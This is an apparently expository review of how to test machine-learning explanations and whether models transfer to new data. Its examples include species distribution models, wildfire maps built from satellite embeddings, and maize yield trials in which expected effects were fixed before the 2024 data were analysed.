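Here cⱼ is the curve for predictor j, shifted to average zero. Shapley values and LIME describe single cases, so Selbæk and Hammer first turn them into a curve by sorting the cases by the predictor's value, dividing them into 20 groups and averaging the contributions in each. The score is the share of the variation in the model's predictions that the rebuilt predictions explain on new cases. Only the constant is fitted, so a flexible second model can't make up for a poor explanation.

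The study applied the test to four kinds of model on 13 real datasets and 9 artificial ones. It also proved that when predictors are independent, adding up partial dependence curves gives the best possible summary that treats each predictor separately. Shapley values did slightly worse in that case, but did best on the real datasets, where predictors depended on each other.

A heating example shows why dependence between inputs matters. The model with the squared term, 100 − 4T + (D − 8 − 0.4T)², correctly predicts a demand of 20 on a 20-degree day in the home town. Adding up its partial dependence curves gives 84, because the curves average over impossible combinations of temperature (T) and daylight (D). ALE and interventional Shapley values both give 20.

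But an explanation can get a high score and still divide the credit incorrectly. Conditional Shapley values add up to the right prediction on every day in the home town, so they would get a perfect score even though they hide the difference between models A and B. The test can rule out explanations that describe a model badly, but it can't show that an explanation would expose a spurious cue closely correlated with the right reason.

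Selbæk and Hammer also tested other measures of explanation quality by deliberately damaging some explanations and checking whether their scores got worse. Two common measures, which give better scores to explanations that concentrate on a few predictors, scored the damaged versions higher. Another measure, infidelity, gave no worse a score to an explanation whose values the researchers had shuffled. Analysts who choose a diagnostic by its published quality score should check whether the score has passed such a test.

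### Unstable weights in linear regression

Correlated predictors cause problems even in models that people can read without a diagnostic. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (Sharma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this in two physics datasets. One gives the temperatures at which 21,263 materials become superconducting, with 81 predictors that are mostly different averages and ranges of the same eight atomic properties. The other gives the movement of 40,000 particles in a simulated glass-forming liquid, with six properties, each averaged over ten distances, as predictors.

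Sharma and colleagues set two conditions for interpreting a model's weights. Each weight should stay similar when researchers fit the model to fresh data from the same source, and physically similar predictors should have similar weights. Linear regression met neither condition, because its weights varied widely between samples and neighbouring predictors could have large weights with opposite signs. The team explains that a model can have these problems even when it predicts new data well.

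The mathematics is simplest with two predictors, scaled to have the same variance, whose correlation is r. Random error in the data makes the estimated weights uncertain:

variance of the sum of the weights ∝ 1/(1 + r)

variance of their difference ∝ 1/(1 − r)

If r is 0.98, the variance of the difference between the two weights is 99 times that of their sum. An error in the difference raises one weight and lowers the other, so similar predictors can end up with weights of opposite sign. This error hardly affects the predictions, because the two predictors nearly always rise and fall together and the errors in their weights cancel out.

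With many predictors, the same thing happens to every combination of them that barely varies in the data. Sharma and colleagues find these combinations from the eigenvectors of the correlation matrix. Each eigenvector is a pattern of weights, and its eigenvalue λ measures how much the data vary along that pattern. The uncertainty along a pattern is proportional to 1/λ, so patterns with tiny eigenvalues can dominate the fitted weights.

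Ridge regression reduces the problem by penalising the sum of the squared weights. In effect, this replaces 1/λ with 1/(λ + α) in the formula for the weights, where α is the strength of the penalty. Sharma and colleagues warn that the weights can change considerably with α while the accuracy stays nearly the same, so the α that predicts best isn't necessarily the best for interpretation.

Stable weights can also be wrong. In the heating records, the standard deviation is 5 degrees for temperature and 2 hours for daylight. Per standard deviation, model A's weights are −20 for temperature and 0 for daylight, and model C's are −10 for both. The squared weights sum to 400 for model A and 200 for model C, the smallest sum of any model that fits the records. Ridge regression with a very small penalty would therefore produce model C every time, although model C fails further north.

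When two predictors are correlated, the data contain few cases where one changes and the other doesn't. This makes the model's weights less reliable, because there is little evidence for how to divide the effect between the predictors. It also makes the diagnostics less reliable, because they have to rely on artificial cases, as partial dependence does, or divide the effect by some convention, as conditional Shapley values do.

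Some researchers remove predictors until none are closely correlated. According to Higgs and colleagues, one team studying monsoon storms did this for every pair with a correlation of at least 0.5. This makes the remaining effects easier to estimate, but each may include the effect of a removed predictor. An analyst can also write an expectation for the joint effect of a group of similar predictors, which the data determine much better than their separate effects. The joint effect still can't distinguish model A from model B, so neither approach replaces data in which the predictors vary separately.

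### When diagnostics disagree

In practice, analysts rarely know the true answer, but they can often see that two methods give different ones. Of the data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84 per cent said they came across such disagreements in their daily work. The team also ran an online study of how people resolve them. *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence* (O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 86 per cent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

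The Lorenz results suggest that it is better to check first whether the methods measure the same thing. A gradient and a Shapley value may both be right even when they disagree, because they measure different things. If two methods measure the same thing against the same baseline and still disagree, at least one of them may be describing the model badly, or the methods may divide interactions between predictors differently.

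Agreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that a model is right for the right reasons either. Higgs and colleagues note that integrated gradients and Shapley-based methods gave almost identical results in earlier studies when they used the same baseline, so two such methods don't provide independent evidence. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that different explanations of them agree more. This may make the explanations easier to use, but a model can still rely on a spurious cue when every method agrees about it.

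Most diagnostics only relate a model's inputs to its outputs. O'Loughlin and colleagues argue that climate scientists should instead seek to understand how a model's components contribute to its behavior. Developers of conventional climate models can often trace an error to a particular component, such as the part that represents clouds, and then improve it. The paper recommends building AI models with components that make this possible, such as layers that enforce the conservation of energy.

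That would make some faults easier to locate and repair. But O'Loughlin and colleagues accept that the parts of a climate model interact in complicated ways, and that conventional models can also be right for the wrong reasons. The mass-conserving river network still lost too much water in a warmer climate, even though it had a component with a clear physical meaning.

### A defence of explanations made after training

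*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that scientists can learn from explanations that are only approximately right. Scientists already learn from simplified models they know are partly false, by keeping track of the simplifications and testing the conclusions. In Oh's view, they can learn from an explanation of a machine-learning model in the same way if they use it to form a hypothesis and then test it on the world.

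His example is a study of type 2 diabetes that trained networks on images of pancreatic tissue. The best network relied less than expected on the cells that make insulin and more on other hormone-producing cells and nerves. The explanations also highlighted fat cells. The researchers then measured the tissue directly and found that clusters of hormone-producing cells were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index. This conclusion rests on the measurements, so it could hold even if the heatmaps described the network poorly.

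Rudin objects that such explanations only approximate the model. Oh replies that a readable model only approximates the world, and people don't dismiss it for that reason. The comparison is fair up to a point, but unlike a readable model, an explanation of a black box can be wrong about the black box as well as about the world. Somebody checking whether the black box is safe to use needs to know about that additional error.

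The defence works well against some of the experimental results. Independent tests can expose false alarms, such as a heatmap that highlights a tag the network doesn't use. Differences between methods are also less worrying if researchers state which question they asked and which baseline they used. Oh accepts that general-purpose methods can be unreliable, and cites a proof that some, including Shapley values, can do no better than random guessing at inferring a network's behaviour. He recommends methods designed for a particular task, such as perturbing the input of interest.

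Oh's argument doesn't solve the problem of missed cues. He lists the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues among the criticisms of these methods, but his replies concern approximation and confirmation bias. If an explanation gives no hint of a cue, researchers have no hypothesis to test. That does little harm in a search for discoveries, where an unhelpful heatmap only wastes time. It matters much more when people approve a model because its heatmap looks clean, since the cue may then go unnoticed until someone uses the model where the cue no longer correlates with the target.

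## Habitat models moved to new regions

Ecologists often use models in places where nobody can yet check the predictions. A species distribution model estimates where a plant or animal could live, based on where people have found it. The modeller looks up the climate, soil and land use at each recorded site and at a set of comparison sites, then fits a model that separates the two groups. The model can then score every square kilometre of a map, including land that nobody has surveyed. Some ecologists also apply it to a future climate or to a continent that the species has only just reached.

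Biologists seldom know for certain that a species is absent from a site, so they compare the sites where it was found, called presence sites, with background points, which are usually just places where someone could have found it. Ecologists often score a model by its AUC, which here measures how well it ranks presence sites above background points. Another common score is the true skill statistic, which is the share of presence sites the model classifies correctly plus the same share for background points, minus 1. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1.

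### Why white hares survive

Betts, Hadley and colleagues (2021) argue in *When are hypotheses useful in ecology and evolution?* that a model is more likely to transfer if the modeller understands the mechanism behind the pattern. Their example is the snowshoe hare, which is white in winter and brown in summer. A survival model trained only on winter data would link white fur to survival. It would fail in summer, when white hares stand out and more of them die. A researcher who had tested the mechanism, ideally by experiment, would have found that hares survive by blending in. A model based on camouflage would work in both seasons.

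Suppose a hare has a 90 per cent chance of surviving a month if it matches the background and a 60 per cent chance if it doesn't. Compared with a brown coat, a white coat raises survival by 30 percentage points on snow and lowers it by 30 on bare ground. The effect of coat colour therefore depends on snow cover. A modeller can't detect this from snowy ground alone, and needs an experiment or summer records.

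Betts and colleagues also distinguish a hypothesis from a prediction. "White hares will survive better" is only a prediction, because it gives a direction without an explanation. The camouflage hypothesis explains the pattern and leads to new predictions, for example that white hares will die more often on bare ground. Such an explanation belongs in a list of expectations, as the reason for each one. Of the 268 ecology and evolution papers that Betts and colleagues sampled, only 26 per cent stated a hypothesis about a mechanism, and 6.7 per cent considered several alternatives.

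The paper supports this plausible argument with examples and earlier literature, but doesn't test whether models built on mechanisms transfer better. Knowing the mechanism helps only if the predictors capture it. A map of average yearly snowfall doesn't show whether snow is on the ground in the week when the hares change colour, so a modeller who understood camouflage could still predict badly with that map. The mechanism also has to work the same way in the new region. Camouflage protects hares from predators that hunt by sight, so on an island without such predators, coat colour might make no difference to survival.

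### Predictors taken from paintings

In *Paintings predict the distribution of species*, Fourcade, Besnard and Secondi (2018) tested whether the usual scores can identify a model with no biological basis. They modelled 509 European species with real climate and terrain variables, and again with "pseudo-predictors" derived from paintings. Most of the models based on paintings still had an AUC and true skill statistic that ecologists would classify as good, and some scored higher than models based on the real variables.

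Spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of nearby places to be alike, lets a model predict where a species lives from the colours of a painting laid over a map. Neighbouring sites get similar colours and species tend to occupy continuous areas, so a flexible model can learn which colours happen to fall inside a species' range. When the modeller splits the sites at random, most held-out sites are close to training sites with nearly the same colours, so the model gets them right too.

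A small invented example shows how the choice of split matters. A species lives in the western three of six regions, and each region contains many sites with the same values:

| Region, west to east | Species | Brightness of painting | January temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Present | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | Present | 70 | 7 |
| 3 | Present | 20 | 6 |
| 4 | Absent | 90 | 4 |
| 5 | Absent | 45 | 3 |
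| 6 | Absent | 60 | 2 |

Suppose a model gives each new site the same answer as the training site with the closest value. With a random split, every held-out site has an identical site in the training data, so brightness and temperature both give perfect predictions. If the modeller instead holds out one whole region at a time, temperature still predicts all six regions correctly, but brightness predicts only regions 1, 3 and 5 correctly, which is no better than chance.

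This method, spatially separated validation, also helped in the real experiment. Fourcade and colleagues varied the distance between the training and test records. On average, the scores distinguished the painting models from the real ones better when the split tested transfer to new areas. The researchers recommend choosing predictors according to each species' ecology and judging models only by how well they transfer to distant areas, but they add that even these scores need great caution.

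Holding out regions can reveal that a model relies on a misleading cue if that cue varies haphazardly across the map, but not if it changes steadily along with the real cause. Suppose the six regions in the example lie 100, 200, 300, 500, 600 and 700 kilometres from a western coast. Distance from the coast would predict every held-out region correctly, just as temperature does, even if the species doesn't need the sea.

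The test region should therefore resemble the places where people will use the model. In *An interpretable and transferable model for shallow landslides detachment*, Patanè, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) used three valleys in the Italian Alps, one to fit their models, one to choose between them and one to test the chosen model. They warn that testing in the training valley might greatly underestimate the error. They trained in Val Chiavenna because its ranges of elevation, slope and vegetation included those of the other two valleys, which reduced the need to extrapolate.

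Landslide maps usually mark all the ground that a landslide crossed, but the slope and soil at the bottom of its path didn't start it. Patanè and colleagues modelled only the points where landslides began, which they expected to have a more meaningful relationship with the terrain. Like the pneumonia model, their model adds up one curve for each continuous predictor, so a geologist can see which conditions seem to start a landslide and which seem to prevent one.

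A random split is still a fair test of a map that only fills gaps within a well-sampled region. *Evaluating AlphaEarth Foundations Embeddings for Wildfire Susceptibility Mapping* (2026) uses random splits to test maps of the Australian state of Victoria, and tests the models separately in other parts of the country. The study also measures how quickly places become less alike with distance:

γ(h) = average of ½ [Z(a) − Z(b)]²

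Here Z is a variable such as slope, and the average is over pairs of places, a and b, that are a distance h apart. A low γ means that places that far apart have similar values. In Victoria, γ for slope and vegetation had risen markedly at a distance of about 3 kilometres. The researchers used this to decide how far from recorded fires to place their comparison sites. A modeller could use the same graph to check whether test sites are too close to training sites.

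### Snails that carry a parasite

Testing a model on held-out regions shows whether its predictions transfer, but not which relationships it uses. To examine those relationships, ecologists often use partial dependence curves, which show how the average prediction changes with one predictor. Singleton, Glidden and colleagues (2024), in *Species distribution modeling for disease ecology*, drew these curves for three species of freshwater snail in Brazil. The snails carry the parasite that causes schistosomiasis, which affects about 6 million people there, and maps of the snails' habitat can show health agencies where transmission is possible.

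The team chose predictors that earlier research or their own fieldwork had linked to snails. A snail's body temperature depends on its surroundings, so temperature should affect its survival and reproduction. The snails live in slow-moving water, so rainfall and drainage should matter, and soil acidity affects the quality of that water. These are good reasons to include the predictors, but most don't imply whether a curve should rise or fall, so they provide a fairly weak test of the model.

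For each species, Singleton and colleagues fitted a random forest, boosted trees and MaxEnt, a method popular among ecologists that usually produces smoother curves. They used data from the whole country, from the south-east and from single states. They divided the sites into ten geographical clusters and predicted each cluster from the other nine. Nationally, the three methods had similar accuracy, with average AUCs that differed by no more than 0.05 for any one species. The curves were much less consistent:

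| Predictor | How the curves compared |
|---|---|
| Distance to a densely populated area | Fairly consistent across species and scales, though smoother in MaxEnt |
| Clay in the soil | Opposite directions in national and state models for two species, with all three methods |
| Temperature in the coldest quarter | Curved for the two species compared, but with different shapes that also varied with scale |

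The clay curves are the clearest reason for caution. Singleton and colleagues point out that the national and state data may cover different ranges of clay, so both curves could describe their own data accurately. Clay could also be a proxy for one thing across Brazil and another within a state. The result would have been easier to interpret if someone had written down beforehand how clay should affect snails, and why. For example, if a biologist had expected clay to help snails by stopping pools from draining, the curve should have risen at both scales, and at least one set of models would have failed that test.

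Agreement between the curves doesn't prove that they are right. Most of the snail records came from a programme to control the disease, whose staff may have searched more thoroughly near people. The team tried to correct for uneven searching by using records of other freshwater animals as background points, but about 95 per cent of those came from a public database whose contributors may have searched in different places from the programme's staff. The curve for distance to a densely populated area could therefore be consistent partly because every model learned the same pattern of searching.

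The team also asked experts who had studied the snails for decades to compare the maps without knowing which method had produced each one. For all three species, the experts thought the national maps from boosted trees best matched what they knew about the snails' habitat, even though MaxEnt had the highest average AUC for two of the species. This evidence is useful but not fully independent, because the experts came from the organisations that had collected most of the snail records.

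The choice of model could change which villages get help. For the snail *Biomphalaria glabrata* in the state of Minas Gerais, the maps from nationally trained and state-trained boosted trees had a correlation of −0.02, so they were essentially unrelated. Singleton and colleagues conclude that accuracy scores aren't enough to choose between models. They advise modellers to fit several kinds of model and have local experts assess both the maps and the curves. They also warn against extrapolating beyond the data or generalising from a single method, and recommend causal studies to find out why a species lives where it does.

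Plant ecologists can check their models against ecological indicator values, a more systematic record of prior knowledge in which botanists rate the conditions each plant prefers. In *Evaluating the ecological realism of plant species distribution models*, Hellegers, Ozinga and van Hinsberg (2020) tested whether each plant's modelled optimum, the point where its curve peaks, matched its rating. The strongest correlation was between the modelled optimum for warmth over the growing season and the temperature rating. Correlations were weaker for precipitation and soil moisture, which relate less directly to the ratings. With a rating for every species, an ecologist can count how often a model gets the optimum wrong instead of judging a few curves by eye.

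### Do ecological choices improve transfer?

If Betts and colleagues are right, models with ecologically relevant predictors should transfer better. Regos, Gagne and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of species traits and environmental predictors on performance and transferability*, tested this on 27 bird species in the mountains between Spain and Portugal, where fires and farmland abandonment had been changing the landscape quickly. They fitted models to bird counts from 2000 and used them to predict counts from 2010, so they tested transfer to a later year rather than to a distant region.

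They wrote out each hypothesis with the comparison that would test it. One hypothesis was that birds respond to several kinds of conditions, so a model that combines them should work better. Some models used three climate variables, some used three types of land cover, and others used three satellite measures of plant growth, such as the date when vegetation is greenest. The combined models drew on all three groups but also had only three predictors, so having more variables couldn't explain any advantage.

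The combination significantly improved accuracy in both periods, as the researchers had expected, but the models transferred acceptably for fewer than a quarter of the species. Adding information from models of the whole Iberian Peninsula didn't solve the problem. The researchers had also expected a bird's traits, such as whether it migrates or needs a specialised habitat, to affect how well a model predicts it. Traits associated with higher accuracy in 2000 weren't necessarily associated with better transfer to 2010, so ecologists can't assume that a model that works well for a species today will also work well in the future.

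Differences in how birds were counted may explain part of the poor transfer. For one of the two tests, observers returned to points they had surveyed in 2000 and used the same method. For the other, they visited new points, stayed for 20 minutes instead of 5, and counted only birds within 80 metres. A model could lose accuracy in the second test even if the birds' relationship with their habitat hadn't changed.

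Another ecologically motivated choice is to let a model learn interactions. The hares' camouflage is one example of an interaction, and *Interaction Effects Do Not Consistently Improve the Transferability of Species Distribution Models* (Viana, Cardador and Clavero, 2026) gives another. An invasive giant bamboo in Japan responds positively to tree cover in cool climates and negatively in warm ones. A model without interactions has to give tree cover the same effect everywhere, so it should transfer badly between cool and warm regions.

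The team fitted MaxEnt and boosted trees to 1,158 species, with and without interactions. They tested some models on independent surveys within a species' native range and others on regions that plants or birds had invaded. Interactions barely changed the average AUC, by −0.003 for MaxEnt and +0.001 for boosted trees. For 84 per cent of species, the two methods did not agree on a significant change. They agreed on an improvement for 8.1 per cent and a deterioration for 8.5 per cent.

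The researchers also could not predict which species would benefit. The size of the training set, the type of organism and the novelty of the new environment explained hardly any of the variation. The gains under the two methods had a correlation of only 0.05. If an interaction had captured something real and stable about a species, both methods should usually have benefited from it.

This is strong evidence against including interactions by default to improve transfer. It is much weaker evidence about interactions that an ecologist chooses for a reason, because the algorithms in this study found their own. Viana and colleagues call these interactions "uninformed" and say that their method can't link them to ecological processes. A fair test of the argument about mechanisms would compare them with interactions that biologists specified beforehand, such as the one between temperature and tree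 cover for the bamboo.

### Wildfire models at eight new sites

The wildfire study compares predictors that people can interpret with ones they can't. The interpretable ones were 22 physical variables, such as slope, rainfall, wind speed and vegetation. The others were embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network produces to summarise data. Google's AlphaEarth Foundations model provides 64 of these numbers for each 10-metre square of land in each year, based on satellite images, climate records and other sources. None of the numbers has a name or a unit, so nobody can say in advance how one of them should affect fire.

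Within Victoria, tree-based models did better with the physical predictors, while neural networks did about equally well with either set. The researchers then applied the models unchanged to eight sites elsewhere in Australia. The table gives the average change in AUC relative to Victoria.

| Site | Physical predictors | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | −27% | +4% |
| Western Sydney and Blue Mountains | −22% | −2% |
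| Kangaroo Island, South Australia | −30% | −28% |
| Leeuwin–Boranup, Western Australia | −36% | −31% |
| Forcett–Dunalley, Tasmania | −41% | −21% |
| Beaudesert–Lamington, Queensland | −45% | −28% |
| Kuranda–Malanda, Queensland | −46% | −36% |
| Alice Springs, Northern Territory | −38% | −43% |

The embeddings transferred far better to Canberra and the Sydney area, which have climates similar to Victoria's. Both sets of models failed in the tropics and the desert. The AUC in Victoria was about 0.95, so a fall of 46 per cent leaves it near 0.5, the score for guessing. Around Alice Springs, both sets missed nearly all the places that had burned.

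So a list of physically sensible predictors doesn't guarantee that a model will transfer, even to a neighbouring region. But the study didn't check whether the fitted models used those predictors sensibly. The tree models relied heavily on solar radiation, wind speed and rainfall, which were among the most coarsely mapped variables. They may have used these variables partly as markers of fire-prone districts in Victoria, much as a model could use the colours of a painting. Partial dependence curves might have revealed this if someone had first written down how each variable should affect fire.

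The researchers suggest that embeddings transfer better because Google's network learned from the whole world, so similar landscapes get similar numbers wherever they are. This is plausible, and the embeddings contain much of the same information as the physical predictors. A small network could accurately estimate many of those predictors, including temperature, rainfall and slope, from the embeddings alone.

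A less reassuring explanation is that the embeddings may show the fires themselves. The fire records and the embeddings both cover 2017 to 2025, and the researchers averaged each place's embeddings over those years, so the averages include images taken after a place had burned. A model that recognised burnt forest would also do well around Canberra and Sydney, but it would not help predict the next fire. Some physical predictors, such as vegetation greenness, could carry the same information, though probably less of it. The researchers mention the need to separate images from before and after a fire, but only to explain why some models gave 2020 so much weight, and they leave that analysis for later work. They also laid the outline of Victoria's January 2026 fires over their maps as an informal check. Those fires started after the last images were taken, so scoring the maps against them would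 help show whether the models had learned where fires are likely or only where they had already happened.

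## Maize trials that fixed their expectations in advance

Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi (2026), in *Measurable Does Not Imply Transportable*, tested explanations against data that had not been used to form them. They used earlier maize trials to estimate how conditions such as heat and water affect yield. They fixed the expected direction of each effect before analysing the 2024 trials, then counted how many effects in those trials went that way. Their preprint hasn't been peer reviewed, but it reports the expectations that failed as well as those that held.

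### The trials and the 16 conditions

The data come from Genomes to Fields, a project that has tested maize hybrids (crosses between two inbred parents) across North America since 2014. *Genomes to fields 2024 maize genotype by environment prediction competition* (Chen, Washburn and colleagues, 2026) describes a public release of the data. The release covers about 180,000 plots of 5,205 hybrids in 272 environments (each one location in one year) from 2014 to 2023, followed by 1,063 hybrids at 23 locations in 2024.

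Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi describe each environment with 16 "environmental concepts". They name only three of these: heat around flowering, water while the grain fills, and water stored in the soil in midseason. They use the concepts to explain two quantities.

One is the average yield of an environment, and the other is the genotype-dependent response, which is how much the yield in an environment depends on the hybrid's genes. This response is measured as the slope of yield along a scale called the first principal component, the single direction along which the hybrids' DNA differs most. The slope shows how much better hybrids at one end of the scale do than those at the other. Suppose hybrids at the high end yield 2 tonnes per hectare more than the others in dry places but 1 tonne less in wet ones. The slope then depends on water, so an explanation of the slope should include water.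 Breeders call this dependence on the environment a genotype-by-environment interaction.

### Comparing explanations from different years

Each explanation is a list of 16 numbers, one per concept. Regression coefficients give the direction of each concept's effect, and Shapley values from boosted trees give its weight, so the numbers are not averaged Shapley values. The boosted trees might use a concept in a different direction from the regression. Agreement between years is evidence more about associations in the data than about how one predictive model works.

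Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi compare two explanations, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

cosine = Σ aⱼbⱼ / (√Σ aⱼ² × √Σ bⱼ²)

A cosine of 1 means that the two lists are proportional, 0 means no overall agreement, and −1 means that every effect has reversed. Suppose the earlier years give −4 for heat and +3 for rain, and the next year gives −3 and +4. The top of the formula is 12 + 12 = 24, and each square root is 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. Other results for the next year would give these values:

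| Next year's explanation | Heat | Rain | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly different | −3 | +4 | 0.96 |
| Twice as strong | −8 | +6 | 1.00 |
| Rain reversed | −4 | −3 | 0.28 |
| Both reversed | +4 | −3 | −1.00 |

The cosine doesn't change when every effect doubles, so it can't test an expectation about the size of the effects. It also needs to be compared with the values expected by chance. The cosine between two unrelated lists of 16 numbers averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.25, or more if a few concepts dominate the lists.

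### Agreement from 2019 to 2024

For each year from 2019 to 2023, Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi compared an explanation built from earlier trials with one built from that year's trials. The median cosine between the two explanations was 0.831 for average yield and 0.295 for the genotype-dependent response, which is only slightly more than one standard deviation above what unrelated explanations would give.

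They repeated the comparison for 2024 with the analysis fixed beforehand. For average yield, they had also forecast an 80 per cent prediction interval for the cosine, and the result, 0.811, fell inside it. They made no numerical forecast for the genotype-dependent response, where the cosine was 0.271.

The table gives the cosines for each year. The average-yield figures are means of five later reruns with different random seeds. The last column shows how similar the genotype-dependent explanation stayed when the researchers resampled the data behind it.

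| Year | Average yield | Genotype-dependent response | Genotype-dependent, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.78 | 0.82 | – |
| 2020 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.87–0.95 |
| 2021 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.86–0.91 |
| 2022 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.87–0.91 |
| 2023 | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.77–0.81 |
| 2024 | 0.81 | 0.27 | – |

The average-yield cosine had been between 0.74 and 0.96 in the previous five years, so 0.811 was unsurprising. It's decent evidence that the earlier pattern continued, but the forecast would have been a harder test if a plausible rival explanation had predicted a different value. The genotype-dependent explanation transferred worse in every year except 2019, when it did slightly better. Ridge regression, used in place of the usual method, gave medians of 0.588 and 0.227, so the order stayed the same but the size of the gap depended on the method.

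Other measures show changes that the cosine partly hides. In 2024, three of the five most important concepts for average yield were the same as before, but the ranking of all 16 correlated at only 0.39 with the earlier ranking. For the genotype-dependent response, none of the top five were the same and the rank correlation was −0.70, so concepts that had ranked high tended to rank low. Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi added these measures after seeing the main result.

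A similar problem appears in *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025), which tracks a model of loan defaults over several years. The cos similarities between yearly lists of Shapley importance were at least 0.991, even though income and employment status became more influential during downturns and credit scores became less so. Importance is never negative, so the cosine between two such lists can't be negative either and tends to be high. Analysts checking whether the ranking has changed should compare the rankings directly.

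### Fourteen of 16 expected directions

The expected directions applied only to average yield. Fourteen of the 16 held in 2024, including the one the researchers had singled out as a control, which was that heat around flowering would lower yield. Heat's value in the explanation was −0.791 in the earlier data and −0.989 in 2024.

Both failures involved water. The researchers expected negative effects for water during grain filling and for midseason soil water, but the 2024 values were +0.892 and +0.247. The first was a serious miss because it is nearly as large as the effect of heat, but a count of correct directions gives it the same weight as a miss on a concept that hardly matters.

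If each direction were an independent coin flip, 14 or more would be right in 137 of 65,536 cases, or about 0.2 per cent of the time. But the concepts are correlated, so the evidence is weaker. Lopez-Cruz, Aguate and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging data from the Genomes-to-Fields Initiative*, found a correlation of −0.54 in these trials between the water available to the crop and the number of hot days. If, in an extreme case, the 16 concepts formed four groups of four, with the directions in each group always right or wrong together, all 16 would be right by chance 6 per cent of the time. For the same reason, the two failures may reflect one unexpected result about water rather than two separate errors.

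In their preprint, Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi call the expected directions biological but give no source or reason for them. If the directions came from agronomy, the 14 successes support what agronomists believe about maize, but if they came from the earlier trials, the successes show only that the old associations persisted. In the second case, a coin flip would be the wrong comparison, and the count would add little to the evidence from the cosine of 0.811, because two explanations that similar usually share most of their directions.

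The expected effect of water is hard to reconcile with other results from the same project. In the northern trials, Lopez-Cruz and colleagues linked severe drought between the appearance of the last leaf and the end of grain filling to a loss of about 2.4 tonnes per hectare. An agronomist who knew this would probably expect more water to raise yield, as it appeared to do in 2024, which would mean that the expectation was wrong rather than the new explanation. But if the concept measures a shortage of water, the expectation was sensible and the 2024 result is strange. The effect could also differ by region, since the same study found no significant effect of drought on yield in the south. Writing down a reason for each expected direction would have made it much easier to tell these possibilities apart.

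### How secure the lock was

Expectations are more convincing when nobody could have adjusted them to fit the results. The organisers of a forecasting contest withheld the 2024 yields from entrants until the contest closed in January 2025. The yields were public by February 2026, when Chen and colleagues described the data. The preprint appeared in November 2026 without a link to a dated public registration, so readers have to take its authors' word that they fixed their expectations first.

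A contest offers better protection. *Global Genotype by Environment Prediction Competition* (Washburn, Varela and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which teams predicted the 2022 yields. The organisers withheld the measured yields and allowed each team at most five sets of predictions. Teams saw their score after each submission, so the protection wasn't perfect, but they could learn little from a single score. Researchers could also protect a list of expected effects by giving it to the organisers before the harvest.

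### Why precise measurement wasn't enough

The genotype-dependent explanation might have transferred badly just because the slope was too noisy to measure. Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi checked this with split-half reliability, the correlation between estimates from two halves of the data. Half the data gives a noisier estimate than all of it, so they corrected the result with a standard formula:

full reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

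With r = 0.554, the full reliability is 0.713, which is far from perfect but means that much of the variation in the slope between environments is real. Agreement with the earlier explanation did not improve as reliability increased. From 2019 to 2020, the split-half reliability rose from 0.352 to 0.798, while the cosine with the earlier explanation fell from 0.822 to 0.006.

The explanations were also stable when the researchers resampled the underlying data. For 2020 to 2023, resampling gave cosines of 0.77 to 0.95, while agreement with the earlier years was between 0.01 and 0.36, so noise in the estimates can't explain the whole difference.

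Reliability and resampling don't test whether a result holds in another year, because both use data from the same year. Suppose the dry sites are hot one year and cool the next. If hybrids of one type do better at the dry sites, a regression may attribute their advantage partly to heat in the first year but not in the second. Resampling within either year would give much the same answer each time, because every sample would contain that year's relationship between heat and dryness.

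The hybrids changed as well as the weather. According to Lopez-Cruz and colleagues, the project crossed one set of maize lines with two standard parents in 2018 and 2019, and a different set with three other standard parents in 2020 and 2021. They found that hybrids cluster genetically mainly by their standard parent. Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi may therefore have placed different kinds of plant on their scale before and after the change. This would fit the timing, because agreement was high in 2019 and almost vanished in 2020.

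That explanation was proposed after the result was known, so it needs its own test. The project grows some of the same hybrids at every location to connect the trials, and an analyst could repeat the comparison with those hybrids alone. If agreement between years improved a lot, the change of plants was probably a major cause. Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi don't claim to know the cause. They say changes in conditions, refitting the model or uncertain estimates could all contribute, and that their genetic scale doesn't represent a biological mechanism. Each year also has few environments from which to estimate the effects of 16 correlated concepts.

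### Random splits and the interaction result

Dividing the environments at random instead of by time made the genotype-dependent explanation look much more reliable than it was, raising the median cosine from 0.295 to 0.512. Leaving out one year at a time and using all the others, including later ones, also raised it, to about 0.45.

A random split puts environments from the same season on both sides, so both explanations reflect much of the same weather and many of the same hybrids. Ecologists hold out whole regions to avoid the same problem with sites that are close in space rather than time. Leaving out a year removes the shared season, but the explanation can still draw on data from later years, which a forecaster wouldn't have. It also draws on more data than a forecast for an early year could, so part of the improvement may come from the larger sample. Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi don't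 call the gap a formal bias, because the tests don't measure exactly the same thing.

For average yield, the random split gave a score of 0.793, slightly lower than the 0.831 from the split by time. The associations between weather and average yield seem to have been stable enough that having training and test data from the same season gave no advantage. An analyst therefore can't correct for a random split by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

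Accuracy can also fall when a test uses new environments. *Using machine learning to combine genetic and environmental data* evaluates models of yield in the same trials. The models' mean accuracy was 0.68 to 0.69 in two tests that didn't hold out whole environments, but 0.42 on unseen environments.

### Grain moisture

An explanation of how hybrids differ can transfer well. Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi repeated the analysis for grain moisture, the amount of water in the harvested grain. The median cosine was 0.907 for average moisture and 0.859 for the genotype-dependent response.

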